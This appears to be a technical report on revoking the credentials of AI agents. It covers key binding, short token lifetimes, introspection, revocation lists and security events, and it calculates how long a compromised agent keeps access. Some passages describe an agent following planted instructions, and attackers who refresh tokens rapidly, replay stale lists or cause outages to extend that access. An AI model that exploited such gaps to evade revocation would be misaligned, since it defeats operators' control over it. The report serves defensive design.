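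Honea's *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026) proposes an Open Revocable Key Standard that would make this possible across providers. The aim is for every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". According to OffSeq's summary of the proposal, also titled *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), each key would name its issuer, and the finder could look up where to report it at a standard address. As with GitHub's service, anyone holding the key could revoke it.

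Truffle Security found that GitHub's filter against uploading secrets does not recognise the formats of 51.8% of the live credentials in its sample. If keys named their issuer in a common format, one scanner could recognise keys from many providers and report them without custom code for each.

The proposal also includes an optional quarantine mode, in which the issuer temporarily restricts the key and notifies the owner before fully revoking it. This reduces the damage from a mistaken or malicious report. However, a quarantined key may still allow some calls, so the value of quarantine depends on what the issuer restricts.

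Sixty seconds is an ambitious target. The issuer in the running example could miss it even if it received the report instantly, because its lag can reach 95 seconds. In Leon's tests, Google's API keys took a median of around 16 minutes to stop working. The word "dying" may leave room for such delays, but even within the sixty-second target, an agent making 20 calls a second could make 1,200 calls.

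The target time is also counted from when someone finds the key, so revocation could meet the target even if the key had sat unnoticed in a public repository for two years. Neither scheme helps when an agent follows planted instructions but its token hasn't leaked, because both rely on finding leaked tokens. The standard is still a draft, and issuers would have to adopt it.

### Binding a token to a key

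An operator can make copied tokens useless without revoking them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to bind a token to a cryptographic key that the agent's software holds. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key.
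2. For every call, the software signs a short proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
3. The gateway checks that the proof is recent and matches the call, that its signature is genuine, and that the key behind it is the one tied to the token.

A thief who has only the token cannot sign a proof, so the gateway refuses the call even before the token is revoked.

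An agent following planted instructions still has the key, so its software signs a valid proof for each harmful call. Lane makes the general point that key binding restricts who can use a token but does not address outdated authority.

If an attacker can run code inside the agent's software and the private key is in an ordinary file, the attacker can copy the key along with the token and use both from anywhere. A hardware security module can prevent the key from being copied, but the attacker can still have the module sign proofs while the software is online.

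Shutting down the software then stops the attacker from getting new proofs, even if the gateways have not yet received notice of the revocation. With an unbound token, a thief can keep using it after the shutdown.

The attacker may have prepared for this by having the module sign proofs with future timestamps. Those proofs would work after the shutdown for as long as the gateway accepted the token. A gateway can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the gateway chose. Fett and colleagues advise issuers to avoid long-lived tokens if their gateways do not use such values.

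Whether key binding would have stopped the Drift thief depends on where Drift would have kept its keys. The thief took the tokens from inside Drift's own cloud environment and would probably have taken any private keys stored beside them. If the keys had been in a hardware module, the thief would have had to keep working through Drift's systems, and that access might have been easier to notice and shut off.

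### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation stops future calls from succeeding. It does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and it cannot recall information someone has already received, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out. To stop a submitted request, the operator has to ask the service carrying it out.

An operator can easily restore a deleted file or correct an altered database row if a backup exists that the agent could not reach. A sent email or a completed payment is harder to reverse, and Piszczek recommends putting a delay or an approval step before such actions to leave time to cancel them.

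Stolen data can also give the thief new access. In the Drift campaign, the thief searched the copied records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for other services. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had pasted them. Revoking Drift's token did not disable these, so Cloudflare had to find and replace them separately. It saw no suspicious activity involving them, but the thief had held the data for more than a week before Cloudflare began searching.

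## Short token lifetimes

An issuer can end an agent's access without sending the gateways anything if it issues signed access tokens that last only a few minutes. Once the operator revokes the agent's authority, the issuer refuses the next refresh, and the agent loses access when its current token expires. This works even if the gateways check only the signature, the expiry time and the token's other fixed fields.

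*Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that refresh tokens let a provider stop issuing new tokens without having to make every access token revocable.

### How long access lasts after a revocation

Suppose the eight gateways in the running example stop fetching the revocation list and rely on expiry alone. If a token lasts *T* seconds, and the issuer records the revocation *u* seconds after issuing it, then

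*revocation lag* = *T* − *u*

The lag is longest, at the token's full lifetime *T*, when the agent has just received the token. If revocation is equally likely at any point in that lifetime, the average lag is *T*/2. For 15-minute tokens, the maximum lag is 900 seconds and the average is 450. At 20 calls a second, an agent could make 18,000 calls during the maximum lag and 9,000 during the average lag. The revocation list had much shorter lags, with a maximum of 95 seconds and an average of about 71.

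Expiry is more dependable than the revocation list, though, because a gateway needs only the token and a clock to enforce it. A lost message or failed download cannot postpone it. All eight gateways read the same expiry time, so access ends everywhere at nearly the same moment, and the agent gains nothing by retrying at another gateway.

The average of *T*/2 assumes that the agent refreshes only when its token expires. An attacker who controls the agent's software can refresh far more often. With a refresh every minute, the newest token has between 840 and 900 seconds left, so the average lag rises to 870 seconds. An issuer could refuse refreshes until the current token has nearly expired, but an uncompromised agent that lost its token in a restart would have to wait for a new one.

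*T* is not quite the maximum, because the issuer may itself consult an outdated copy of the registry. Say the operator revokes the agent at noon and copy A records the change. Just under five seconds later the agent refreshes through copy B, which still lists it as valid, and the issuer grants a new token with a full 15 minutes on it. The longest lag is therefore

*copying delay* + *T* = 5 + 900 = 905 seconds

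or 18,100 calls. An agent that refreshes on a normal schedule will rarely benefit. Even if all its refreshes go to a copy that is a full five seconds behind, its next one falls inside the five-second window in about 1 of 180 revocations. It then gains another 900 seconds, which raises the average from 450 to 455. An attacker who refreshes every second will nearly always hit the window, provided some of the requests reach the slow copy.

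A five-second copying delay adds little to a 900-second token lifetime, but the delay can be much longer. For instance, if an AWS Region lost contact with Northern Virginia, a five-minute lifetime would not cut off an agent that kept getting new credentials in that Region. Reading an up-to-date copy at every refresh removes the copying delay.

### Why the refresh token has to go too

Revoking only the access token achieves almost nothing here, because the gateways never check its status and the agent can use its refresh token to get a new access token. The OAuth revocation standard allows an issuer to revoke the matching refresh token when asked to revoke an access token, but does not require it. An operator should therefore also revoke the refresh token or, better, everything the issuer has granted to that agent. NIST would forbid issuers to accept a refresh token linked to a suspected compromise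 until the user has signed in again.

A refresh token can give wider access than the access token it came with. Microsoft ties its refresh tokens to a user and an application but not to a particular service, so the application can use one to get access tokens for any service it has permission to use. Refresh tokens also last much longer than access tokens. By default, Microsoft's expire after 90 days without use and otherwise remain valid until someone revokes them, according to its *Configurable token lifetimes*.

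Some issuers make each refresh token valid for a single use and send a new one with every reply. If a thief uses the stolen token first, the agent's attempt fails, which should lead the issuer to revoke the whole chain of tokens. *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025), guidance for research infrastructures, warns that issuers can revoke tokens by mistake this way. This could happen if a reply is lost and the agent tries again with a token it has already used. Single-use tokens also don't help detect an agent that is following planted instructions, because nobody else is using its refresh token.

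In the stale-copy case, if copy B issues a new refresh token along with the new access token, revoking only the old refresh token may leave the new one working. Recording the revocation against the agent's whole grant covers both refresh tokens.

An agent that acts on its own behalf often has no refresh token. Its software signs in with a secret or a private key whenever it needs an access token, so the operator has to disable that sign-in to stop the agent from getting new tokens.

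### The cost of frequent renewal

If *N* agents each renew once per token lifetime *T*, the issuer handles *N*/*T* renewals a second. The table gives this rate for the 10,000 agents in the running example. The longest lag includes stale refreshes, but the average does not.

| Lifetime | Average lag | Longest lag | Most calls after revocation | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 s | 450 s | 905 s | 18,100 | 11 |
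| 300 s | 150 s | 305 s | 6,100 | 33 |
| 60 s | 30 s | 65 s | 1,300 | 167 |
| 30 s | 15 s | 35 s | 700 | 333 |

To beat the revocation list's 95-second maximum by expiry alone, the operator needs a token lifetime below 90 seconds, and the issuer then handles more than 110 renewals a second. By comparison, the eight gateways together downloaded the list eight times a minute. Each renewal involves authenticating the agent, reading the registry and signing a token, but a well-built issuer can handle even 333 renewals a second without much difficulty. If the gateways instead looked up every call with the issuer, and every agent made one call a second, the issuer would face 10,000 lookups a second.

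Issuing a separate token for each service multiplies the number of renewals. Microsoft issues each access token for one combination of user, application and service. If every agent in the running example used all eight gateways and needed a separate token for each, 30-second tokens would require about 2,670 renewals a second.

Renewing tokens also takes the agent some time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests lifetimes of "say 5mins" as one way to make tokens revocable, and lists the added latency as a drawback. The delay looks small. If a refresh takes a tenth of a second, an agent with five-minute tokens spends about 0.03% of its time refreshing, and its software can do this in the background before the old token expires.

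### What keeps lifetimes from shrinking further

Renewal load alone would allow the running example much shorter tokens. Reliability is the harder constraint.

Agents can't renew tokens while the issuer is down, so very short lifetimes remove much of a signed token's ability to work through an outage. The AARC Community warns in its research guidance that an unavailable issuer can become a single point of failure for access. If 10,000 agents hold 15-minute tokens and renew at expiry, about a third of them lose access at some point during a five-minute outage. With 60-second tokens, all of them lose access within the first minute.

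Renewing tokens early helps agents keep working when the issuer is down. If agents renew halfway through a 900-second lifetime, each always has at least 450 seconds left, enough to last through an outage of seven and a half minutes, though they must renew twice as often. But a revoked agent then also keeps its access for at least 450 seconds, and the average lag rises from 450 seconds to 675. A gateway cannot distinguish an agent that failed to reach the issuer from one that the issuer refused, since both hold unexpired tokens, so any margin that keeps good agents working through an outage also prolongs a compromised agent's access.

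Renewals can also arrive all at once. If an operator starts 10,000 agents in the same second and gives them 900-second tokens, the issuer gets no requests for nearly 15 minutes and then 10,000 together. For this reason, Microsoft gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes by default. Random lifetimes between 720 and 900 seconds would spread the running example's first round of renewals over three minutes, at about 56 a second, without raising the maximum. The end of an outage causes a similar rush, because every agent whose token has lapsed requests a new one immediately. A random wait before each retry spreads these requests out.

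Clocks set another limit. The issuer writes the expiry time by its own clock, and the gateway compares it with a different one. If a gateway's clock runs 30 seconds fast and the gateway allows no leeway, it refuses a 30-second token from the moment of issue. If the clock runs 30 seconds slow, it accepts the token for twice as long as intended. Leeway prevents the wrongful refusals but also extends a revoked agent's access:

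*longest lag* = *copying delay* + *lifetime* + *leeway*

Microsoft adds five minutes for clock differences to its tokens in SAML, an older format that many web applications use for sign-in. A gateway that gave 60-second access tokens the same allowance would accept them for up to 365 seconds after a revocation. Halving the lifetime to 30 seconds would double the renewal load and reduce that maximum only to 335 seconds. An operator who wants very short tokens should therefore synchronise the clocks and reduce the leeway first. This is fairly easy within one organisation, but harder when other companies run some of the gateways.

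Finally, a task can run longer than its token lasts. *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) describes this problem in scripts that fetch tens or hundreds of thousands of items. The token expires partway through, and the script fails with a "401 Unauthorized" error unless it includes code to renew the token. Agent software that renews tokens automatically avoids this failure, except when the agent gives a background job its access token but not its refresh token. The job then stops when the token expires, perhaps with half its changes made.

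Tasks take even longer when an agent has to wait for people. South points out that an agent may act hours or days after the user's instruction. If access tokens last five minutes, such an agent needs a refresh token that lasts for days, so the refresh token now carries the long-lived authority. This is still an improvement, because the agent sends its refresh token only to the issuer, which can check the registry each time.

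As Zhu and Wang note, expiry also does not stop an operation that a service has already accepted unless the service checks the token again before completing it.

### Sessions that outlast the token

A gateway can undo the benefit of short tokens by checking the token once, opening a session and then trusting the session. The same can happen with a connection that stays open for hours if the gateway checks the token only at the start. If the session lasts *S* seconds and the agent opens it just before its token expires, the longest lag becomes

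*copying delay* + *T* + *S*

In the running example, an eight-hour session would give a compromised agent up to 29,705 seconds of access, enough for about 594,000 calls. Reducing the token lifetime from 15 minutes to one would shorten that time by only 14 minutes.

Microsoft's documentation gives an example with human users, but the timers add up the same way for agents. An organisation requires users to sign in every hour. A user whose access token lasts an hour renews it at 59 minutes, just under the limit, and receives a new one that lasts 90 minutes. The next sign-in prompt therefore comes about two and a half hours after the first.

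A gateway can avoid the problem by ending each session no later than when the token that opened it expires. Under the Model Context Protocol, it can check the token that arrives with each HTTP request.

### Short-lived web certificates

The web moved towards short lifetimes earlier, for much the same reason. A website presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, to prove to browsers that it controls its domain name. Authorities can revoke certificates through published lists or online status checks. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, reports that browsers often ignore both methods and that the case for shorter certificates rested partly on their unreliability. In 2023 the industry approved certificates that expire within seven days and need neither revocation method.

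The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of ordinary certificates from 398 days to 47 in stages. The limit fell to 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Stanford limits its certificates to 199 days, one day below the current maximum (*Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*).

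The same vote reduced how long an authority may reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Reusing an old check is the certificate equivalent of a stale refresh. If a domain changes hands just after a check, the previous owner might obtain a certificate on the last day the authority can rely on that check. Under the old limits, that certificate could have lasted until 796 days after the check. The 2029 limits reduce this to 57 days. Shortening certificate lifetimes alone would have reduced it only to 445 days.

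### Lifetimes in use

Current advice for agents strongly favours short-lived credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a stable identity record and short-lived, narrowly limited authority. The operator can then let the authority lapse without losing the record of what the agent did. NIST said in August 2026 that many people who deploy short-lived agents do not realise the credentials should be equally short-lived. In *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, Artis (2026) complains that agents run for a few minutes while their credentials last fifteen, and proposes that each credential expire when its task ends.

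Most issuers' default token lifetimes are much longer than fifteen minutes. Access tokens from Okta's built-in authorization server last 60 minutes, and customers cannot change this. Google Cloud's default for service accounts is also 60 minutes, and Microsoft Entra's defaults are mostly longer.

According to Microsoft, Entra customers can set token lifetimes from ten minutes to a day for many applications, but not for managed identities, the accounts that Azure maintains for software running on it. An operator whose agents use managed identities therefore cannot shorten token lifetimes this way. Other agents, at 20 calls a second, can still make 12,000 calls before a ten-minute token expires, and the ten-minute minimum rules out the five-minute tokens in the capability-token proposal.

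NIST recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources and perhaps single-use tokens for the riskiest. Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice sets a one-hour default and refuses requests for longer lifetimes. Its stated reason is that it could not cut off a compromised session with eight-hour tokens until they expired.

Hardt and colleagues also recommend a default lifetime of one hour for tokens that gateways verify offline, with a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of six hours. They chose the maximum to match typical incident response times. That limit makes sense for researchers browsing data in a web portal but is poorly suited to a fast agent, though their guidance does not cover multi-step automated delegation.

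| Issuer or guidance | Access token lifetime | Most calls at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* | 5 minutes, suggested | 6,000 |
| Okta, built-in server | 60 minutes, fixed | 72,000 |
| NIST, draft guidance | Up to 1 hour | 72,000 |
| Microsoft Entra, usual default | 60 to 90 minutes | 108,000 |
| Hardt and colleagues, offline verification | 15 minutes to 6 hours | 432,000 |
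| Microsoft Entra, with revocation messages | 20 to 28 hours | About 2 million if the message never arrives |

The call counts are based on the longest lifetime in each row and exclude copying delay and leeway. A one-hour lifetime is a more reasonable compromise for a person than for an agent that makes calls this quickly.

The protocols that agents use to communicate may not require short token lifetimes. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* lists missing limits on token lifetime as a weakness, and reports that one protocol recommends short-lived tokens but leaves enforcement optional. Where a protocol does not enforce a limit, the operator has to set one at the token issuer.

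Even a five-minute lifetime is too long for a token held by an agent that can make a payment or delete a database. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving every agent its own short-lived identity and validating that identity at each critical operation. An operator could then keep 15-minute tokens for harmless reads and have the gateway check with the issuer before allowing a payment.

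## Checking for revocation when a token is used

A gateway that checks a token's status when the token is used can refuse a revoked token long before it expires. The gateway can query the issuer, search a list it downloaded earlier, or act on a message the issuer sent when it revoked the token. These methods differ mainly in how much traffic they create and how old the gateway's information can be.

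### Asking the issuer

Suppose the compromised agent in the running example calls a payment tool. With introspection, the tool's gateway sends the issuer the token and credentials that identify the gateway. The issuer checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, and whether this gateway may accept it. If the "active" field in the reply is true, the gateway still has to check that the token's permissions cover the payment.

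Richer requires the issuer to run every check that applies to the token. This keeps gateways simple, but an issuer that omits the revocation check will return "true" to every gateway that queries it about a revoked token.

The issuer also returns "false" for a token it does not recognise, or one that this gateway has no permission to query. A misconfigured gateway can therefore refuse calls from uncompromised agents, and the response does not show why. Wrongly accepting calls is more dangerous. If the gateway's own credentials are invalid, the issuer returns an error with no "active" field, and gateway code that refuses calls only when it reads "false" will let every call through.

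The extra round trip slows each call. An agent that makes 20 calls a second, one after another, spends 50 milliseconds on each. If introspection adds 10 milliseconds, the agent slows to about 17 calls a second. If the issuer is across an ocean and the check takes 90 milliseconds, the agent slows to about seven. Neither delay matters much to an agent whose model takes a second to choose each call.

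The load on the issuer is a bigger problem. If all 10,000 agents ran at full speed and the gateways cached nothing, the issuer would have to answer 200,000 lookups a second. It would also have to be up all the time, because a gateway without a cache cannot check any token while the issuer is down. An issuer with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

### Caching the reply

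Caching the replies reduces the load but brings back some of the revocation lag. If the gateway caches replies for ten seconds and queries a registry copy that is five seconds behind, the delays can add up to 15 seconds, enough for the agent to make 300 calls with a revoked token.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other cache durations. It assumes that every agent runs at full speed through a single gateway.

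| Cache duration | Longest lag | Most calls after revocation | Lookups per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 5 s | 100 | 200,000 |
| 1 s | 6 s | 120 | 10,000 |
| 10 s | 15 s | 300 | 1,000 |
| 60 s | 65 s | 1,300 | 167 |

A one-second cache seems worthwhile here because it removes 95% of the lookups and adds only 20 calls to the maximum. For slower agents that each make one call a second, it removes almost no lookups, while a ten-second cache still removes about 90%. Caching also removes fewer lookups when agents spread their calls across gateways, because each gateway keeps its own cache. If every agent used all eight gateways, a ten-second cache would leave up to 8,000 lookups a second.

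Richer forbids gateways to cache a reply beyond the expiry time it contains, and notes that highly sensitive environments can turn caching off.

*JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection* (Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, 2025) added an option to the standard that also lets an issuer sign its replies. A gateway can keep a signed reply as evidence of what the issuer sent, but a cached signed reply goes out of date in the same way as an unsigned one.

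### Revocation lists

The simplest revocation list contains the identifiers of revoked tokens that have not yet expired, with the issuer's signature and the time of issue. The gateway verifies the signature, loads the identifiers into memory, and applies one more test to each call:

*accept* = the usual token checks pass **and** the token's identifier is not on the list

Looking up a token in the issuer's revocation list takes microseconds, but a token's absence from the list means only that the issuer had not revoked it when compiling the list.

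The revocation list stays short because expired tokens drop off it. According to the documentation for Legant, an authorisation service for AI agents, the list's length is at most the rate of revocations multiplied by the longest token lifetime. With one revocation a minute and 15-minute tokens, the list has at most 15 entries.

A breach can make the list much longer. If an identifier takes about 40 bytes and the operator revokes the tokens of all 10,000 agents, the list grows to 400 kB. Eight gateways can easily download that once a minute. A provider with 10,000 gateways would have to send 4 GB a minute during a breach, when fast delivery matters most.

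An agent can also hold many valid tokens. If an attacker refreshed every second for the last 15 minutes before the revocation, the agent has about 900 unexpired tokens, and the issuer has to list them all. NIST says in its December 2025 draft guidance that cutting off all of a compromised user's access tokens is extremely complicated in distributed systems, and perhaps technically impossible. The issuer can avoid part of the problem by listing the agent instead of its tokens, with a rule such as "refuse anything issued to this agent before noon". That takes one entry however often the agent refreshed, but the gateways need software that applies such rules.

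### Status lists with one bit per token

A status list stores one bit for each token the issuer has created, usually 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. When the issuer creates a token, it assigns the token a position in the list and writes that position and the list's address into the token. The gateway downloads the list, reads the bit at that position, and refuses the token if the bit is 1.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies such a list for the IETF, which also publishes the OAuth standards. An earlier draft by Looker and colleagues applies the list to JWTs and to several digital credential formats, including those used for mobile driving licences. The World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List uses the same idea for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements such as diplomas.

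A status list covering one million tokens takes one million bits, which is 125 kB before compression. A plain list at 40 bytes per identifier reaches that size at 3,125 revoked tokens, or about 0.3% of the million. The status list also compresses well because it is mostly zeros. If the issuer has revoked 1,000 of the million tokens at random, their positions contain about 1.4 kB of information, and ordinary compression gets reasonably close to that. A plain list of the same 1,000 tokens would take 40 kB.

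Short-lived tokens use up positions quickly. If the 10,000 agents in the running example each renew every 15 minutes, the issuer creates 960,000 tokens a day, so a list of one million positions is full after about 25 hours. The issuer can reuse a position after its token expires, but if that token was revoked, the issuer must first wait until every copy of the list showing the revocation has expired. Otherwise, a gateway with an outdated copy would refuse the new token.

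A status list therefore seems better suited to credentials that last for months than to 15-minute tokens. In the running example, where the operator rarely revokes anything, a plain list is smaller and simpler. A status list could still help an operator who wants more than two statuses. With two bits per token, it can mark a token as suspended, which suits a suspected compromise that may be a false alarm.

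### How old a list may be

The issuer can put an expiry time on the list so that gateways do not rely on an old copy forever. The list has to stay valid for longer than the interval between downloads, or the gateway will have no valid list for part of each cycle. The validity period also needs some extra time to allow for failed downloads.

Suppose each gateway in the running example may use a list for 180 seconds after downloading it, which allows it to miss two downloads, and then refuses all calls until it gets a new one. If downloads start failing at the worst moment, the longest lag is

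*copying delay* + *publication interval* + *age limit* = 5 + 30 + 180 = 215 seconds

or 4,300 calls. Without an age limit, the agent could continue until its token expired, for up to 18,000 calls.

An attacker who controls the connection between the issuer and a gateway could replay a list from before the revocation, and its signature would be genuine. Legant guards against this by giving each list a version number that only increases. A gateway rejects any list with a lower number than its current one. The attacker can still block new lists altogether, and only the age limit protects against that.

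Lists protect privacy better than introspection. Introspection shows the issuer which gateway each agent is using and when, and the reply can identify the user the agent works for. Richer suggests leaving such details out, or giving each gateway a different identifier for the same user. A gateway that downloads a whole list does not reveal which token it is checking, if the list covers enough tokens. The World Wide Web Consortium's version therefore requires room for at least 131,072 entries.

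If the revocation list is public, an attacker who knows the identifier of the compromised agent's token can watch for it on the list and use the seconds before the token stops working to make the most valuable calls. The issuer could restrict downloads to authenticated gateways, but public caches could then no longer help distribute the list.

### Legant's three tiers

Legant lets an operator choose one of these approaches for each gateway. It issues signed tokens and records each token's identifier in a database. Its documentation calls "instant offline revocation" physically impossible, because a gateway that never contacts the issuer cannot detect a revocation the issuer has just made.

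| Tier | What the gateway checks | Longest lag | When the gateway cannot get the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The issuer's database, on every call | None: it refuses the next call | Refuses the call |
| B | A signed list, downloaded regularly | Download interval plus up to 5 s | Accepts the token until it expires, unless the operator changes this |
| C | Signature, expiry and other fixed fields | The token's remaining lifetime | Not applicable |

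These are design properties, not measurements. Tier A also depends on the gateway reading the copy of the database that recorded the revocation.

In Legant's example for tier B, the gateway downloads the list every ten seconds, and a web cache may hold it for another five. The longest lag is therefore 15 seconds, the same as for introspection with a ten-second cache in the running example. Eight gateways downloading every ten seconds make 48 requests a minute, whereas introspection with a ten-second cache takes at least 1,000 lookups a second. Downloads increase with the number of gateways and lookups with the number of tokens in use, so when there are many agents and few gateways, a frequently updated list gives the same protection with far fewer requests.

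Introspection without a cache still detects revocation faster than a revocation list does, and it can give the gateway up-to-date permissions. It also works for opaque tokens, which a list alone cannot validate.

### Sending events to gateways

A gateway that downloads a list of revoked tokens every ten seconds will find nothing new in most of its downloads. The issuer can instead send a message whenever it revokes a token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standardises such messages. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* describes them as asynchronous security webhooks, which are messages that one service sends to another's web address. The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP) builds on the framework and defines events such as session revocation. A companion profile covers hijacked accounts and compromised credentials.

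Each event is a short signed record that identifies the account or session, the type of event and the time. According to Security Boulevard (2025), the receiving service verifies the signature, matches the event to an account, and then ends the account's sessions, removes its access or requires a new sign-in.

A gateway that accepts signed tokens also has to keep a record of the revocation, since the agent will present the same token again. It could store a rule to refuse any token issued to that agent before the revocation. It can delete the rule once the last of those tokens has expired, which takes 15 minutes in the running example.

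Matching the event to the right account is a weak point for agents. If an event names an employee but the agent has its own identity, the gateway may not connect the two, in which case the agent keeps its access. If all of an employee's agents use the employee's account, an event about one of them may cut off the rest.

The issuer can deliver events by push or by poll. With push delivery, it sends each event to an address at the gateway as soon as it can. If that takes one second, the agent in the running example can make 20 more calls. But the gateway has to accept incoming connections from the issuer, which many company firewalls block. With poll delivery, the gateway requests new events from the issuer and confirms those it has received. Polling every ten seconds allows the agent up to 200 calls. The gateway can shorten the delay by leaving its request open until an event arrives, which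 is nearly as fast as push, but the issuer then must keep a connection open for every gateway.

The framework's protocol is asynchronous, and the issuer completes the revocation without waiting for the gateways, so events can arrive late or not at all. Security Boulevard therefore overstates the framework's reliability when it says that signals spread immediately and consistently across all connected systems. A gateway that restarts may lose the rules it had in memory, and a new gateway that starts during a busy period has missed earlier events. Both need a full list of revocations before they accept any calls, so events work best as a fast addition to a list.

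A gateway can also send events to the issuer. A tool server that detects strange behavior by an agent could report it, and the issuer could then revoke the agent's tokens for every other service. This shortens the detection delay at those services, where the agent may not have done anything suspicious yet.

### Microsoft's longer tokens

Under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, a service notified of a critical event rejects the affected token and sends the client software back to Entra, which checks whether to issue a new one. Only client software that can handle this response receives tokens that last up to 28 hours. Ordinary tokens last about 75 minutes on average, according to Identity Authority's *Token Lifetime*.

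Longer-lived tokens need fewer renewals. With 10,000 agents, extending the token lifetime from 75 minutes to 24 hours reduces the load on the issuer from about 2.2 renewals a second to 0.12.

Whether the change also improves security depends on how many events get lost. An ordinary 75-minute token has 37.5 minutes left on average when someone revokes it, and a 24-hour token has 720. Suppose every event that arrives takes 15 minutes, the longest delay Microsoft mentions, and a fraction *p* never arrives. The long tokens have the shorter average lag as long as

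15 × (1 − *p*) + 720 × *p* < 37.5

which holds if *p* is below about 3%. A well-run system should lose far fewer events than that, so the trade probably favours Microsoft's customers on average. The worst case is much longer, though, at 28 hours instead of 90 minutes. An operator worried about one very damaging agent should prefer to have events and short tokens together.

### Standards and official guidance

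Most of the specifications behind these methods are finished or nearly so.

| Specification | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection | Lets a gateway ask the issuer about a token | IETF standard since 2015 |
| JWT response for introspection | Lets the issuer sign its answer | IETF standard since January 2025 |
| Token Status List | One or more bits per token | Approved; final editing under way in June 2026 |
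| Bitstring Status List | One or more bits per verifiable credential | W3C Recommendation since May 2025 |
| Shared Signals Framework and CAEP | Sends security events between services | Final since 2 September 2025 |
| Global Token Revocation | Asks the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens | Draft of February 2026 |

Global Token Revocation covers only the step before these checks. In Parecki's proposal, a request to the issuer "starts the process" of revoking the tokens. The gateways still need introspection, a list or an event to detect the revocation.

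Agent protocols largely let whoever runs the gateway choose how to check for revocation. Since 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required a tool server to validate each access token, confirm that the issuer intended it for that server, and return an error if it is invalid or expired. The protocol does not specify how to check for revocation, so a server can comply by checking a token's signature and expiry without checking whether it has been revoked. South recommends that tool servers leave authorisation decisions to a dedicated authorization server instead of writing their own logic, which would at least give them a single place to check for revocation. He also wants operators to be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly.

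On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced its final guidance on protecting tokens, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that the guidance covers the tokens AI agents use but not the wider risks of giving agents access, for which the two agencies are developing separate guidelines. The guidance is voluntary and keeps the draft's one-hour limit on access tokens. In *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, Pogorelec (2026) lists revocation among the subjects it addresses.

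In its December 2025 draft, NIST accepted that issuers cannot always revoke self-contained tokens immediately and everywhere before they expire. It recommended that issuers offer revocation as far as possible and consider the Token Status List and Global Token Revocation. It also required them to propagate the revocation of an identity token (which records who signed in) to every connected system, but set no time limit.

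The draft's most practical requirement for an operator may be that cloud providers must tell customers how revocation works and how far it extends. The vague figures in providers' documentation suggest that customers often lack this information. The final text may differ from the draft, since Mascellino reports that nearly 250 public comments shaped it.

NIST's draft also describes central lookups as typically more secure than self-contained tokens, because the server can end a session when needed, but less practical for large decentralised systems and for programs calling APIs. Agents mostly call APIs, so an operator may be able to run a lookup for only some of those calls.

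### When the gateway cannot learn a token's status

Any of these checks can fail because the issuer is down, the network is broken or the list is too old. The gateway then has to either allow the call (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

The case for failing open is that outages affect every agent and compromises affect very few. Suppose the issuer in the running example is unavailable 0.1% of the time, healthy agents each make one call a second, and the operator revokes ten compromised agents a year. If the gateways introspect every call without a cache and fail closed, they refuse about 315 million legitimate calls a year. If they fail open, a compromised agent can use its token only during outages in the 15 minutes, at most, after revocation. At 0.1% downtime, that gives all ten agents together about nine seconds of access a year, or 180 calls.

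This calculation assumes that outages and compromises are unrelated, but an attacker who can cause an outage has good reason to do so just before the operator revokes the token. They might block the gateway's connection to the issuer, or overload the issuer by sending gateways a flood of made-up opaque tokens, each of which needs a new lookup. If the gateways fail open, the attacker's token works until it expires. Limiting the number of failed lookups per client makes such a flood harder to carry out, and gateways that receive signed tokens can discard forgeries without contacting the issuer.

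The count of 180 calls is also a poor measure of the harm. For a gateway in front of a payment tool, refusing thousands of legitimate calls for a few minutes may be much less harmful than accepting a single harmful one.

Legant's default response to a failure depends on the tier. If the gateway looks up the token on every call, it refuses the call when the database returns an error or the token identifier is unknown. If it uses a downloaded list, it relies on token expiry once the list is out of date, unless the operator sets an age limit (30 seconds in Legant's example). An operator who chooses the list for its resilience would probably want that default, but should know about it before putting a dangerous tool behind the gateway. With 15-minute tokens, a broken download can extend a revoked agent's access from 15 seconds to 15 minutes, with no refused calls to alert anyone.

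An age limit is a compromise between failing open and failing closed. During an outage, the gateway keeps working from its last list until the list reaches the age limit, then stops. With a 180-second limit, a one-minute outage would not interrupt healthy agents. A limit of a few minutes therefore seems a better default for most tools than either extreme.

### Choosing by type of action

A gateway can choose how to check for revocation based on which tool the agent is calling. For example, it can do a lookup for a payment and use the local list for a read. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the calls in the running example.

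| Action | Check | If the status is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public or low-risk data | Local list | Allow until the token expires |
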